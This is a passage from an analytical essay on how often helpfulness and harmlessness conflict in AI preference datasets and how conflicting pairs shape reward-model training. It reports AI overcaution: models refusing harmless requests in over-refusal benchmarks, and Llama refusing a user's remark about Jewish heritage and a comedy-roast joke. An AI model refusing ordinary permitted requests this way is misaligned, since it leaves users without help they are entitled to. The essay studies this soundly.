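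The researchers interpret their data more pessimistically. They stress that for each criterion, 39–46% of votes went to an answer that was no better than the other. In 19.8% of votes, the preferred answer had no advantage on any of the criteria. They conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety, which is a reasonable warning to anyone who uses preference votes to certify a medical chatbot. But nearly all of the 39–46% are ties rather than conflicts. Some of these ties may be between two harmful answers, since clinicians gave the most preferred model a failing score for harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings.

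The researchers also tested how well different ratings predicted the clinicians' choices, using pseudo-R², where 0 means no improvement over guessing and 1 means perfect prediction. Accuracy and harmlessness together scored 0.551, while length, clarity and completeness scored 0.588. All the features combined scored only 0.731, so the two sets must overlap a lot. Clinicians often rated the clearer and more complete answers as safer and more accurate too. Good traits may tend to occur together, or there could be a halo effect, where a good impression of an answer raises all its ratings. Whether an answer refused or referred the user elsewhere had almost no predictive value (0.0002), so these data contain little of the conflict between complying and refusing that is common in safety datasets.

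Safety may have less influence on the general public's choices. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants scored up to four answers to their opening message and continued with the highest-scoring model. Afterwards, they rated that model on attributes such as fluency, factuality and safety, and rated how much each attribute had influenced their choice.

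The two ratings were highly correlated for fluency, factuality and helpfulness. For instance, people who thought the model had been factual tended to say that this was why they chose it. The correlation was much lower for safety. Kirk and colleagues infer that being safer may only weakly affect whether people choose a model.

Kirk and colleagues point out that people may still value safety in general but have conversations that don't raise any safety concerns, or may find none of the available answers safe. In either case, safety gives them little reason to prefer one answer to another. We can't calculate a conflict rate from the study because participants rated only their preferred model on each attribute.

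### Estimating the rate for a whole training mix

Developers combine comparisons from many sources. For example, NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a reward model trained on HelpSteer3, some of the public votes from LMArena (a site where people compare chatbots), and synthetic safety data. The model predicts a helpfulness score for each answer in a pair and a ranking of the two. It doesn't score harmlessness separately, so we couldn't use its outputs to calculate how often helpfulness and harmlessness conflict.

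Preference comparisons were only one part of the training. NVIDIA also used reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and other tasks where software or another model could check the answer. Before that, it fine-tuned the chat model on more than 18 million examples, some of which showed different ways of refusing unsafe requests.

To estimate the conflict rate across all of a developer's comparisons, we need to know what share concern safety. In Anthropic's 2022 data, 44,000 of the 162,000 comparisons (27%) came from red-teaming. A developer that collects more data on other skills could have a much smaller share. I'll assume 5% for illustration, though this figure doesn't come from a published recipe.

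If a share s of the comparisons concern safety, and safety pairs have a conflict rate of c₁ while the rest have a rate of c₂, the overall rate is

s × c₁ + (1 − s) × c₂.

For safety pairs, we can use the BeaverTails rate of about 54%. For other pairs, we can use either 18%, which is typical of UltraFeedback, or 3%, which is close to the rate for correctness in HelpSteer.

| Share of safety pairs | Overall rate if other pairs conflict at 3% | If other pairs conflict at 18% |
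|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.5% | 18.4% |
| 5% | 5.6% | 19.8% |
| 10% | 8.1% | 21.6% |
| 27% | 16.8% | 27.7% |

If 5% of pairs concern safety, they add 2.7 percentage points to the overall conflict rate in both columns. Most of the uncertainty comes from the conflict rate for ordinary requests. Safety pairs account for about one in seven conflicts if that rate is 18%, and nearly half if it is 3%.

These figures appear to support the weak version of the optimist's first premise, that agreements outnumber conflicts. The reverse would be true only if safety pairs made up about 90% of the data. The stronger version, that agreements far outnumber conflicts, is less certain. With 5% safety pairs, the ratio of agreements to conflicts is about 17 to 1 at the lower rate for ordinary requests and about 4 to 1 at the higher rate.

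These totals combine conflicts between helpfulness and harmlessness on safety prompts with conflicts between helpfulness and correctness or truthfulness on other prompts. An estimate for helpfulness and harmlessness alone depends on how ties are counted, because two answers to an ordinary request are usually equally harmless. Suppose that 5% of pairs concern safety, with no ties and a conflict rate of 54%. Of the other 95%, suppose that nine in ten tie on harmlessness and the rest have a conflict rate of 7%, similar to the clinicians' rate. Conflicts then make up 3.4% of all pairs. The usual definition of a conflict rate excludes ties, which leaves 14.5% of pairs, and 23% of those are conflicts.

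Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict in 3.4% of the comparisons a model is trained on, and in 23% of those where harmlessness favours one of the answers. The 23% figure is more relevant to whether a model can treat the two as the same trait.

Outsiders can't do this calculation with real numbers for the leading closed models, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the full set of comparisons behind their current models. We don't know how many of those comparisons concern safety, whether labellers judge the traits separately, or what happens to ties. OpenAI's safe-completion training scores each answer separately for safety and helpfulness, so the company could calculate a conflict rate for its own models' answers, which might be very different from the rate in BeaverTails. But if safety pairs made up 5% of the data, even a conflict rate of 75% among them would raise the overall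 rate by only about one percentage point.

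## What red-teaming and refusal datasets compare

Safety datasets mostly contain four kinds of pair, and not all of them set helpfulness against harmlessness:

| The two answers | More helpful | Less harmful | Conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safe and an unsafe answer to a harmful request | Usually the unsafe one | The safe one | Usually |
| Two safe answers | Either | Often a tie | Seldom |
| Two unsafe answers | Usually the more detailed one | Usually the vaguer one | Often |
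| An answer to a harmless request and a needless refusal | The answer | A tie, or the answer | No |

These entries take helpfulness to mean doing what the user asked. An unsafe answer can be rated less helpful if it is incompetent, or if annotators credit the other answer for good advice, as they did in the bribery example from PKU-SafeRLHF. When both answers are unsafe and the more helpful one is also more harmful, the harmlessness label identifies the less harmful of two answers the developer doesn't want.

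### How many pairs put a safe answer above an unsafe one

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* checked whether the pairs in two standard datasets match the simplest picture of safety training, in which the preferred answer is always safe and the rejected one is always unsafe. The datasets were PKU-SafeRLHF and the single-turn conversations in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset. GPT-4o-mini marked each answer safe or unsafe under a policy covering dangerous content, hate speech, sexually explicit material and harassment.

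| | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs checked | 43,452 | 49,388 |
| Winner unsafe | 82.2% | 6.6% |
| Loser safe | 2.1% | 87.2% |
| Winner safe, loser unsafe | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Both safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Both unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Winner unsafe, loser safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

The last three rows follow from the others by subtraction. In PKU-SafeRLHF, for instance, 17.8% of pairs had a safe winner and 16.0% had a safe winner and an unsafe loser, so 1.8% had two safe answers. The researchers kept only the 10,931 of 92,840 pairs that fit the simple picture.

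They describe the PKU-SafeRLHF labels as "effectively inverted", because the winning answer is only the safer of the two and is often harmful itself. Their example is a question about hiding a licence plate to get free petrol. The winning answer gives a muddled tip, and the losing answer is only a question about whether anything would help. That label does look wrong, but the table suggests such cases are rare. GPT-4o-mini classified only 0.3% of pairs as having an unsafe winner and a safe loser. In most of the other pairs, both answers were unsafe, and the label may have correctly picked the milder one.

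A high conflict rate in this kind of data doesn't mean that annotators mostly faced a choice between complying and refusing. Li and colleagues found a 53.8% conflict rate in BeaverTails, PKU-SafeRLHF's sister dataset. Suppose PKU-SafeRLHF had the same rate. Only 16.3% of its pairs contain one safe and one unsafe answer, and 1.8% contain two safe ones. Even if all of these pairs were conflicts, the remaining 35.7 points, about two thirds of all conflicts, would have to come from pairs of unsafe answers. The share in BeaverTails could be lower, because its answers may have been safer.

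HH-RLHF has the opposite make-up, with two safe answers in 85% of pairs. The researchers explain this by saying that the losing answer in the dataset is less helpful, not less safe, which is true only of the helpfulness half. *Llama 2* counts about 44,000 comparisons in Anthropic's red-teaming data, whose conversations average three turns. A single-turn sample of 49,388 pairs must therefore come partly, and probably mostly, from the helpfulness task, where many requests are harmless.

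In one HH-RLHF pair, a user asks for a senator's home address. The labeller preferred the reply "Sure, what's your question?" to one that politely declines. The researchers worry that such pairs teach a model to prefer compliance. But the preferred reply doesn't reveal the address, so the pair hardly tests whether the labeller would sacrifice privacy for helpfulness.

GPT-4o-mini's safety labels are also uncertain. To check them, two of the researchers labelled 200 answers from the models they later tested. GPT-4o-mini had labelled 100 of these answers unsafe and the researchers labelled 112 unsafe, so GPT-4o-mini may be slightly lenient.

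### The pairs that Meta left out of Llama 2's training

Meta sorted its safety comparisons into similar groups in 2023. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two answers from different versions of the model, and recorded whether each was safe. According to *Llama 2*, the preferred answer was safe and the other unsafe in 18% of the safety data, both were safe in 47%, and both were unsafe in 35%.

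Those shares add up to 100% because Meta excluded every pair in which annotators had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one. It did so because it believed that people will also prefer safer responses. We can't tell from the shares how many pairs this rule removed.

Two examples in Meta's own appendix seem to count against that belief. A response explaining how Ponzi schemes work scored 0.98 on the helpfulness reward model and 0.21 on the safety reward model. A refusal to help someone sell cars that don't run scored 0.20 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety. Meta picked these examples to illustrate the tension, so they don't show how common it is.

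For example, suppose annotators compare a refusal with a working answer for each of 100 similar borderline requests, and prefer the refusal 80 times. A Bradley–Terry reward model fits these labels best by scoring the refusal log(80/20), or about 1.4 points, above the answer. If the developer excludes the 20 pairs where annotators preferred the answer, every remaining label favours the refusal. Widening the gap then always improves the fit, so the labels no longer limit its size. The remaining data makes the annotators look unanimous, although they preferred the answer in a fifth of the original comparisons.

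Some of those 20 judgements may have been mistakes. Anthropic's early red-teamers often recorded the wrong choice, and dropping errors like theirs improves the data. But the rule also drops pairs in which an annotator decided that a large benefit outweighed a small risk, and those are the pairs from which the model would have learned where the trade-off lies.

Which pairs the rule removes depends on what annotators were asked to judge. If they judged only helpfulness, every pair in which an unsafe answer beat a safe one is a conflict, and the rule removes them all. A conflict rate measured on the remaining pairs would then include only conflicts between two safe answers or two unsafe ones. If annotators judged which answer was better overall, many conflict pairs remain, but only those in which annotators preferred the safer answer.

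Other teams copied Meta's practice. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) cited it when filtering 297,000 comparisons from Peking University, in which some of the preferred answers were labeled unsafe. They required every preferred answer to be safe, which is stricter than Meta's rule because it also removes pairs with two unsafe answers. This left 95,000 pairs for training and 10,000 for testing, or 35% of the comparisons.

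### Teaching a model when not to refuse

If refusals are always the preferred answer in the data, a model may learn to refuse too much. *Safer-Instruct* (2023) warned that training on its safety preferences alone would have this effect. The researchers therefore built a set of 9,000 pairs, half about safety and half about ordinary requests. In the ordinary half, the preferred answer did the task, and the rejected one was a safe reply taken at random from the safety half. Because that reply was written for a different question, a model could learn to reject it as irrelevant without learning to avoid needless refusals.

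NVIDIA used a more careful version of this design for Nemotron 3 Nano. For each harmful prompt, the preferred answer is safe and the rejected one is unsafe. For each safe prompt, the preferred answer is direct and the rejected one is a refusal that NVIDIA instructed a model to write. The candidate answers came from five open models, and a content-safety classifier helped sort them. NVIDIA then randomly chose one preferred and one rejected answer for each prompt.

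In the safe-prompt half, the answer is more helpful than the refusal, and the two usually tie on harmlessness. Such a pair is an agreement pair only if the refusal does some harm, such as by keeping medical information from someone who needs it. In the harmful-prompt half, the unsafe answer usually does more of what the user asked, so most pairs are probably conflict pairs, though the single verdict doesn't show the conflict.

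The usual way of calculating a conflict rate excludes ties, which gives an odd result here. Suppose half the pairs have safe prompts and half have harmful ones, every safe-prompt pair ties on harmlessness, and the unsafe answer is more helpful in 80% of the harmful-prompt pairs. The conflict rate is then 80%, because all the safe-prompt pairs are excluded. Yet a model could satisfy every verdict in the dataset by answering safe prompts and giving safe replies to harmful ones.

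NVIDIA sets the trade-off when it decides which prompts are harmful. Suppose 40 prompts ask about the same risky subject in nearly the same words, and 30 of them end up in the harmful half. If the model can't distinguish the two groups, its training data amounts to a refusal-like answer beating a full one 30 times and losing 10 times. The best-fitting score gap is log(30/10), or 1.1 points in favour of the refusal-like answer. If only 10 were in the harmful half, the gap would be the same size in favour of the full answer. The sorting therefore determines how much weight caution gets against helpfulness for these requests, even though nobody compared the benefit of an answer with its risk.

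These pairs also provide little evidence about compromises between helpfulness and harmlessness. A safe reply to a harmful prompt may well include some useful information, but the data never pairs it with a flat refusal or a slightly more detailed reply.

A second half may not always be necessary. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* trained three models with DPO on its filtered pairs, which always rank a safe answer above an unsafe one. The trained models refused only 0.0–1.6% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a test of over-refusal. Their safety guardrails had been removed before this training, which may have left more room for safety training before it caused over-refusal.

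Meta found more of a problem when it varied the amount of safety data used to train Llama 2. One prompt in *Llama 2* asks for jokes for a comedy roast. With 10% of the safety data, the model wrote a joke. With half or more, it refused and recommended humour that wouldn't hurt anyone. Between 10% and 100%, the helpfulness score fell from 0.66 to 0.38, while the safety score rose from 0.18 to 0.93. Most people would call the refusal needless, but Meta's two reward models rank the joke and the refusal in opposite orders, which makes them a conflict pair. A safety scorer that treats mild rudeness as harm can make a harmless request count as a conflict.

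### Tests for over-refusal

XSTest and OR-Bench measure how often models refuse harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. XSTest also includes unsafe prompts with a matching structure, so a model can't do well by answering everything.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, ran both tests on 21 open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download. Two of the 21 also served as judges of the replies. These are some of the results on OR-Bench:

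| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts given an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

Across all 21 models, the two error rates were almost uncorrelated (−0.03). Llama and DeepSeek look like opposite ends of a trade-off, but Qwen does well on both measures and Airavata does badly on both.

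This is good evidence that a model can be safe on this test without refusing many harmless requests. It is weaker evidence that the trade-off doesn't exist, because a correlation near zero could result from two opposing effects. Differences in skill push the correlation up, since a model that is better at recognising danger makes fewer errors of both kinds. Differences in strictness push it down, since a stricter model refuses more harmless requests but answers fewer harmful ones. With only 21 models, the 95% confidence interval is also wide, from about −0.46 to 0.41. Al Hasan and Biswas found that their judges agreed well on refusals but much less on which answers were harmful.

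Some of the refusals are harmful as well as unhelpful, such as those Chehbouni and colleagues found for prompts about particular groups. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16% of the harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people in ToxiGen, a dataset about hate speech. When a user wrote about being proud of their Jewish heritage, Llama-3-8B replied that it couldn't provide a response that might seem discriminatory.

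Larger commercial models rarely refuse just because a subject is controversial. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4.1-Fast, with 17 prompts about each of 400 books, half of which had faced restrictions. The models refused 30 of the 40,800 prompts, or 0.07%, and 27 of those refusals concerned restricted books. Newer models have since replaced several of the six. Questions about books are also much easier than the prompts in XSTest, so these results are weak evidence of how models handle requests that could do real damage.

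*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) shows the difference between easy and borderline prompts. It tested safeguards for diffusion language models, which fill in text over several passes. With two of the existing safeguards, refusals on ordinary science, maths and coding questions stayed below 1% on average. On the borderline prompts in XSTest, they raised the refusal rate from 12.2% to about 20.6% and 28.3%, while the researchers' own method raised it to only 15.6%. A developer who looked only at the ordinary questions would conclude that all of these safeguards barely reduce helpfulness.

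Newer tests focus on the boundary between harmless and harmful requests. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) pairs each harmless prompt with a harmful one built around the same word or idea. It also includes harmless requests that sound harmful, for example because they use figurative language or technical policy terms. To make sure these requests were harmless, the researchers discarded the 58 of 4,120 that a classifier labeled harmful. This check is sensible, but it also removes some of the hardest cases, since a harmless request that the classifier mislabels is the kind that a chat model might also misclassify.

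*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) includes prompts that have both a harmless and a harmful reading. A response counts as unsafe if its content would be harmful under the harmful reading, even if it adds caveats. It counts as an over-refusal if it withholds help that the harmless reading calls for. The first rule takes priority.

On many prompts, a model can satisfy both rules by answering the harmless reading and leaving out the dangerous details. But if a harmless user needs those details, no response can satisfy both, because supplying them is unsafe and withholding them is over-refusal. Giving the first rule priority weights harm so heavily that no amount of help to the harmless user can make up for content that someone else could misuse.

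### How users vote on refusals

In open chat comparisons, people ask whatever they like and vote for the answer they prefer. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, studied almost 50,000 such votes from Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena. Pasch labelled 3,500 responses by hand, then trained a classifier to separate refusals on ethical grounds from those on technical grounds, such as having no access to current data.

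| Type of response | Win rate | Win rate against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 36% | – |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 4% |

Even normal answers won less than half the time, presumably because users could also declare a tie. Both kinds of refusal leave the task undone, so the gap between them suggests that users object to more than not getting an answer. Ethical refusals did better when the prompt was clearly sensitive, such as one involving illegal content, and when the refusal was detailed and specific to the request.

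A user may vote against a refusal because it was needless, in which case there was no conflict, or because the user wanted something harmful and got it from the other model. Users also have little reason to consider harm to others when they vote, so their votes probably reflect helpfulness more than a balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. Users penalize refusals less on sensitive prompts, which suggests that some of them accept a justified refusal.

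A user study, *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), found less evidence of this. Compared with a full answer, direct refusals worsened people's reactions the most and partial compliance the least. The type of response explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found it, while the user's intent explained only 0.04%. If voters judge in the same way, their votes carry little information about whether a refusal prevented harm.

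People also react to refusals by leaving. Chat models answer with some randomness, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) compares these cases in public chat logs to estimate the effect of the refusal itself. For risky prompts, it measures whether the user sent another message after the first reply. In 7 of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with enough data, a refusal lowered the chance of another message by about 3 to 17 percentage points, with the largest drop for the original GPT-4 from March 2023. The other six showed no clear effect.

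Users who send another message aren't necessarily satisfied. Some are trying again after a refusal, which Kireyev thinks explains the one sizeable positive estimate, for GPT-3.5. But the logs do show that the same model can refuse a risky request one time and answer it another, so developers who sample two responses per prompt will get some pairs in which one refuses and the other complies, even without trying to.

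Whether the refusal wins such a pair depends heavily on who is labelling. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) looked for the features that best predict people's choices in seven preference datasets. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between paired answers, used a language model to describe each feature, and estimated how much the feature changed an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant. They excluded questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths.

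In the LMArena data, refusing was the feature annotators disliked most. It lowered the win rate by 31% and appeared in 16% of the data. In HH-RLHF, engaging with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing lowered the win rate by 14% and appeared in 9% of the data. Deflecting or expressing uncertainty instead of answering directly also lowered the win rate by 14%, so even the HH-RLHF labels don't always favour caution.

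Movva and colleagues warn that developers who mix such datasets may give a model contradictory signals. NVIDIA trained its reward model on both a subset of LMArena votes and the synthetic safety pairs. If that subset still included votes against justified refusals, the safety pairs would have had to outweigh those votes. Measuring the conflict rate within either dataset alone would not reveal this contradiction.

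When Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful examples in the LMArena data where votes had favoured compliance, performance on the safety portion of RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, rose by 37%, with no loss in overall performance. This suggests a fairly small group of votes caused much of the damage to safety. The new labels may still have reduced helpfulness, because a general test of reward models may contain few of the borderline requests where users would notice a loss.

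## How much a minority of conflicting comparisons can teach a model

Movva and colleagues' relabelling result suggests that a fairly small group of comparisons can have a large effect on a reward model. A conflict rate weights every pair equally, but a model learns more from some pairs than from others. Even if only 6% of a developer's comparisons are conflict pairs, they may supply nearly all the information about how to trade helpfulness against harmlessness.

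### Why agreement pairs leave the trade-off open

Suppose a reward model scores each answer as

a × helpfulness + b × harmlessness,

where a and b are positive. We can describe a pair by how far the preferred answer is ahead on each trait. For example, (1, −0.8) means that it is 1 point more helpful and 0.8 points less harmless. The model ranks a pair (x, y) correctly if ax + by is above zero.

Any positive weights fit an agreement pair such as (1, 1). The conflicting pair (1, −0.8) requires a/b to be above 0.8. If people also preferred an answer that was 1 point less helpful and 2 points more harmless, a/b would have to be below 2. Together, the two conflicting pairs put the trade-off weight on helpfulness, a/(a + b), between 0.44 and 0.67.

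This only works if the label records an overall preference. Dual labels show which answer is more helpful and which is less harmful, but not which should be preferred overall, so a developer who uses them still has to choose how much weight to give each trait or, as in Safe RLHF, set a limit on harm.

Agreement pairs carry some information about the weight if people's choices are noisy. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people choose the better answer more reliably when it is further ahead, so their error rates on different agreement pairs depend on a and b. Suppose a and b are both 1, and we shift a little weight from harmlessness to helpfulness. The predicted probability of the choice stays the same on (1, 1), changes slightly on (1, 0.5) and changes a lot on (1, −0.8). Fisher information measures how precisely data can determine the weight. For one comparison, it equals p(1 − p) times the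 squared change in the score gap per unit of weight shifted, where p is the predicted probability of the choice. That gives 0.04 for (1, 0.5) and 0.80 for (1, −0.8), so the conflict pair provides as much information as about 21 of those agreement pairs.

### The same problem in choice experiments

Health researchers face this problem in discrete choice experiments. These surveys ask people to choose between options that differ in several ways, such as cost and waiting time, to find out how much of one attribute they will give up for another. *Using discrete choice experiments to measure preferences* gives the example of a medical testing service with 24-hour opening, same-day appointments, quick results and no fee. Almost everyone would choose it, so the choice wouldn't help researchers estimate how much each attribute matters, and they exclude such "dominant" options. *Patient preferences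 for key organizational features of primary cardiovascular care in Quebec* and the tutorial *Understanding Uptake of Digital Health Products* also exclude them for this reason.

In *Exploring Community-Based Options for Reducing Youth Crime*, people chose between a youth programme and a greater police presence. Each option had one of three levels of effectiveness and one of three costs, giving nine versions of each and 81 possible pairs. The researchers removed 45 pairs in which the options matched on effectiveness or cost, and 18 in which one option was better on both. The remaining 18 all required a trade-off. Half of the 36 pairs without ties therefore involved a conflict, as we'd expect for unrelated traits, and the researchers deliberately raised that share to 100%.

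A developer of chat models shouldn't go that far. People in a choice experiment can read the cost and effectiveness of each option, but a reward model has to learn from text what makes an answer helpful or harmless. It can learn a lot about good answers from pairs where the same answer is both more helpful and more harmless, though not much about the trade-off.

### How hard each pair pushes during training

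Conflict pairs can also have a disproportionate effect on training because they are often close calls. With the Bradley–Terry loss, the push on a pair's score gap equals the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong order. If the labelled winner is m points ahead, this loss factor is

1 / (1 + e^m).

When a and b both equal 1, the agreement pair (1, 1) has a gap of 2 and a loss factor of 0.119, while the conflict pair (1, −0.8) has a gap of 0.2 and a loss factor of 0.450. If 20% of pairs are like this conflict pair and the rest are like the agreement pair, conflict pairs contribute 0.2 × 0.450 = 0.090 to the average push and agreement pairs contribute 0.8 × 0.119 = 0.095. Conflict pairs therefore supply nearly half of the average push, even though they are only a fifth of the data.

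The share changes as the model learns:

| Weights (a, b) | Loss factor, agreement pair | Loss factor, conflict pair | Conflict pairs' share of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 20% |
| (1, 1) | 0.119 | 0.450 | 49% |
| (3, 3) | 0.002 | 0.354 | 97% |

At the start of training, the model scores all answers the same, so every pair affects its updates equally. As its predictions become confident on pairs where helpfulness and harmlessness agree, those pairs contribute little, and most of the remaining effect comes from pairs where the two conflict.

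These figures depend on the trait differences I chose. An agreement pair with two nearly equal answers, such as (0.1, 0.1), also has a gap of 0.2 and a loss factor of 0.450, while a conflict pair such as (3, −0.5) has a factor of only 0.076. The factor shrinks as the gap grows, so a conflict pair has a large factor only if its two trait differences roughly cancel.

The direction of the change in weights matters more for the trade-off. Each pair changes the weights a and b by its loss factor times its trait differences. The agreement pair raises both weights by 0.119, so the difference between them stays the same. The conflict pair raises a by 0.450 and lowers b by 0.360.

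The example also assumes that the label always favours the more helpful answer. If people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model with equal weights, they prefer the more harmless answer in 45% of such pairs. The opposing updates then cancel on average, and the model learns the weights that people used. A real network also has far more than two weights, so the effect of a pair depends on how its text resembles that of other pairs.

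### Why conflict pairs may have the worst labels

If people find conflict pairs hard to judge, the labels that matter most for the trade-off will also be the least reliable. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, tested a theory of why some choices are harder than others. Like the reward model above, their theory treats an option's value as a weighted sum of its attributes. They score the ease of a comparison by dividing the difference in total value by the sum of the absolute weighted differences on each attribute. An agreement pair scores 1, the maximum, because nothing offsets the better option's advantages. With equal weights, a conflict pair with differences of (1, −0.8) scores 0.2/1.8, or about 0.11.

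In an experiment by Shubatt and Yang, participants chose phone plans for a customer with known data usage. Each plan had two to four kinds of cost, and one plan was always cheaper overall. Some questions appeared twice, and people changed their answer about 5% of the time when one plan was better on nearly everything. With the strongest trade-offs, they changed it more than four times as often. They also took longer, felt less certain and made more mistakes. The pattern remained after the researchers controlled for the difference in total cost, so it did not arise solely because the plans were nearly equal in value.

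If errors are independent, changing 5% of answers implies that 2.6% are wrong, and changing 20% implies that about 11% are wrong. In a dataset where a fifth of the pairs are conflicts, an error rate of 11% on those pairs and 2.6% on the rest would put about half of all the wrong labels in the conflict pairs.

Anyone can calculate the correct choice of phone plan, so the error rates for chat data could be quite different. But the Safe RLHF annotators' lower agreement on overall preferences is consistent with the phone-plan result. Asking about one trait at a time may give more reliable labels, but the developer then has to decide how to trade the traits off.

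Mislabelled agreement pairs can do damage too. In the example with equal weights, such a pair has a loss factor of 0.881, about seven times that of a correctly labelled one.

### How small the minority can be

Experiments on game-playing agents give some idea of how many unusual cases a model needs to learn the intended goal. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained an agent to find cheese in a maze. In most training mazes the cheese was in the top left corner, so going to the corner worked almost as well as going to the cheese. The researchers varied the share of mazes in which the cheese was elsewhere.

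With standard training, the agent learned the wrong goal until these mazes made up about 10% of the total. A harder game with keys and chests had a similar threshold, but in a third game 1% was enough. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) had reported a large improvement in a different game when only 2% of the levels separated the intended goal from the wrong one.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also proved that a small minority of unusual cases may not be enough. If training stops once the agent's average score is within some margin of the best possible, and the unusual cases make up no more than that margin, an agent that pursues the wrong goal can still meet the standard. By the same reasoning, a developer who accepts a reward model that ranks 95% of pairs correctly may not notice that it gets every conflict pair wrong, if those are only 3% of the data.

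Some training methods look for cases where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable score and train it more on those. In the cheese maze, the agent learned the right goal with every such method the team tried when 1% of cases were unusual. But in the game with keys and chests, one of the methods did worse than standard training because it estimated the best achievable score badly.

These thresholds don't carry over directly to preference data. The games always gave the correct reward in the unusual cases, whereas the labels on conflicting comparisons may be wrong. Chat models also start with knowledge from pretraining, which could help them learn from fewer examples.

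### Training on different shares of conflict pairs

Li and colleagues tested the effect of conflict pairs on chat models more directly. They drew training sets of equal size in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of pairs were conflicts. Some sets came from BeaverTails, with labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the others from HelpSteer, with labels for correctness and verbosity.

They then trained Alpaca-7B with two methods based on DPO. "DPO soups" trains a separate model on each trait's labels, then averages the models' parameters. MODPO trains on one trait's labels and adjusts the loss using a reward model for the other. In both methods, the developer sets a weight for each trait, and different weights produce models with different trade-offs.

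On average, the models got worse on both traits as the share of conflicts rose. The decline was larger for helpfulness and harmlessness than for correctness and verbosity. With 90% conflicts, DPO soups produced models barely better than the starting model. The team repeated the BeaverTails test of DPO soups on Llama 2 7B, a stronger model, and found the same pattern.

The opposing pull of two added DPO losses, described earlier, shows why this happens. Let w be the weight on the helpfulness label, and let P be the model's implied probability of preferring the more helpful answer. On a conflict pair, the helpfulness label's push minus the harmlessness label's push is

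w(1 − P) − (1 − w)P = w − P.

Before training, P is 0.5. When the two labels conflict and have equal weights, their pushes cancel and the model learns nothing from the pair. Even with w = 0.8, the net push starts at only 0.3. When the labels agree, the net push starts at 0.5 whatever the weights.

DPO soups averages the models instead of adding the losses together, but the effect is similar. If 90% of the labels are opposed, the two models move in roughly opposite directions from their starting point, and their average ends up close to it.

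But reducing the share of conflicts also narrowed the range of trade-offs, so changing the weights made less difference to the model's behaviour. Li and colleagues suspect this is because removing conflicts makes the data less varied. I think a simpler explanation works, at least for DPO soups. With no conflict pairs, the labels for the two traits are identical, so the method trains essentially the same model twice, and averaging the copies can't produce a different trade-off.

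The experiment doesn't prove that conflict pairs do harm, because the training sets were the same size and adding conflict pairs meant removing agreement pairs. Every pair in the 0% set contained an answer that was better on both traits, compared with one pair in ten in the 90% set. Models trained on more conflict pairs may have done worse because they saw fewer of these answers.

### Writing answers that are better on both traits

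Li and colleagues address conflicting pairs by adding a third answer that beats both originals on both traits. They combine models trained on each trait, using several weightings, to generate candidates. A model then reviews and rewrites each candidate. The team keeps a new answer only if the trained models' implicit DPO scores rank it above both originals on every trait and at every mixture of traits they tried. From 2,500 conflicting pairs in BeaverTails, they obtained 2,102 such answers.

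Each new answer forms two agreement pairs, one with each original answer. Further training on these pairs improved BeaverTails scores by an average of 2.1 points for helpfulness and 3.0 for harmlessness. The method didn't help when the team applied it to pairs that had no conflict.

The new answers weren't always as good as the filter's results suggested. On average, separate reward models scored them as much more harmless than the originals, but 0.4 points less helpful than the answers that had originally won on helpfulness. In one example, the question was how the United States should stop people on welfare from having children. The rewritten answer begins by defending people's right to make their own reproductive choices, then repeats much of the original, including its aim of preventing those births.

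The new pairs also contain almost no information about the trade-off. Li and colleagues could still offer a range of trade-offs because they had first trained a model on each trait's original labels. For some requests, such as the pyrotechnician's question about firing circuits, there may be no answer that is both as helpful as the full instructions and as safe as a refusal.

### Selecting pairs by reward consistency

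Xu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency*, select pairs by a similar rule. They call a pair "reward-consistent" if reward models score the preferred answer higher on every trait. They prove that, for two existing DPO-based methods, adding a second trait pushes against the first if and only if the pair is not reward-consistent.

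To test the rule, they started with a model trained for harmlessness and trained it further on helpfulness data from UltraFeedback. They measured harmlessness on a set of harmful requests, and helpfulness by how often GPT-4o preferred the model's answers to those of an earlier version.

| Further training | Harmless answers | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| All pairs | 56.5% | 72.3% |
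| Inconsistent pairs only | 43.1% | 74.1% |
| Consistent pairs only | 91.0% | 43.4% |

Training on the consistent pairs improved both traits, but the resulting model was much less helpful than one trained on the full dataset. Xu and colleagues suggest that this may be because it was trained on fewer pairs. The harmlessness test contains only harmful requests, so it can't show whether a model refuses harmless ones.

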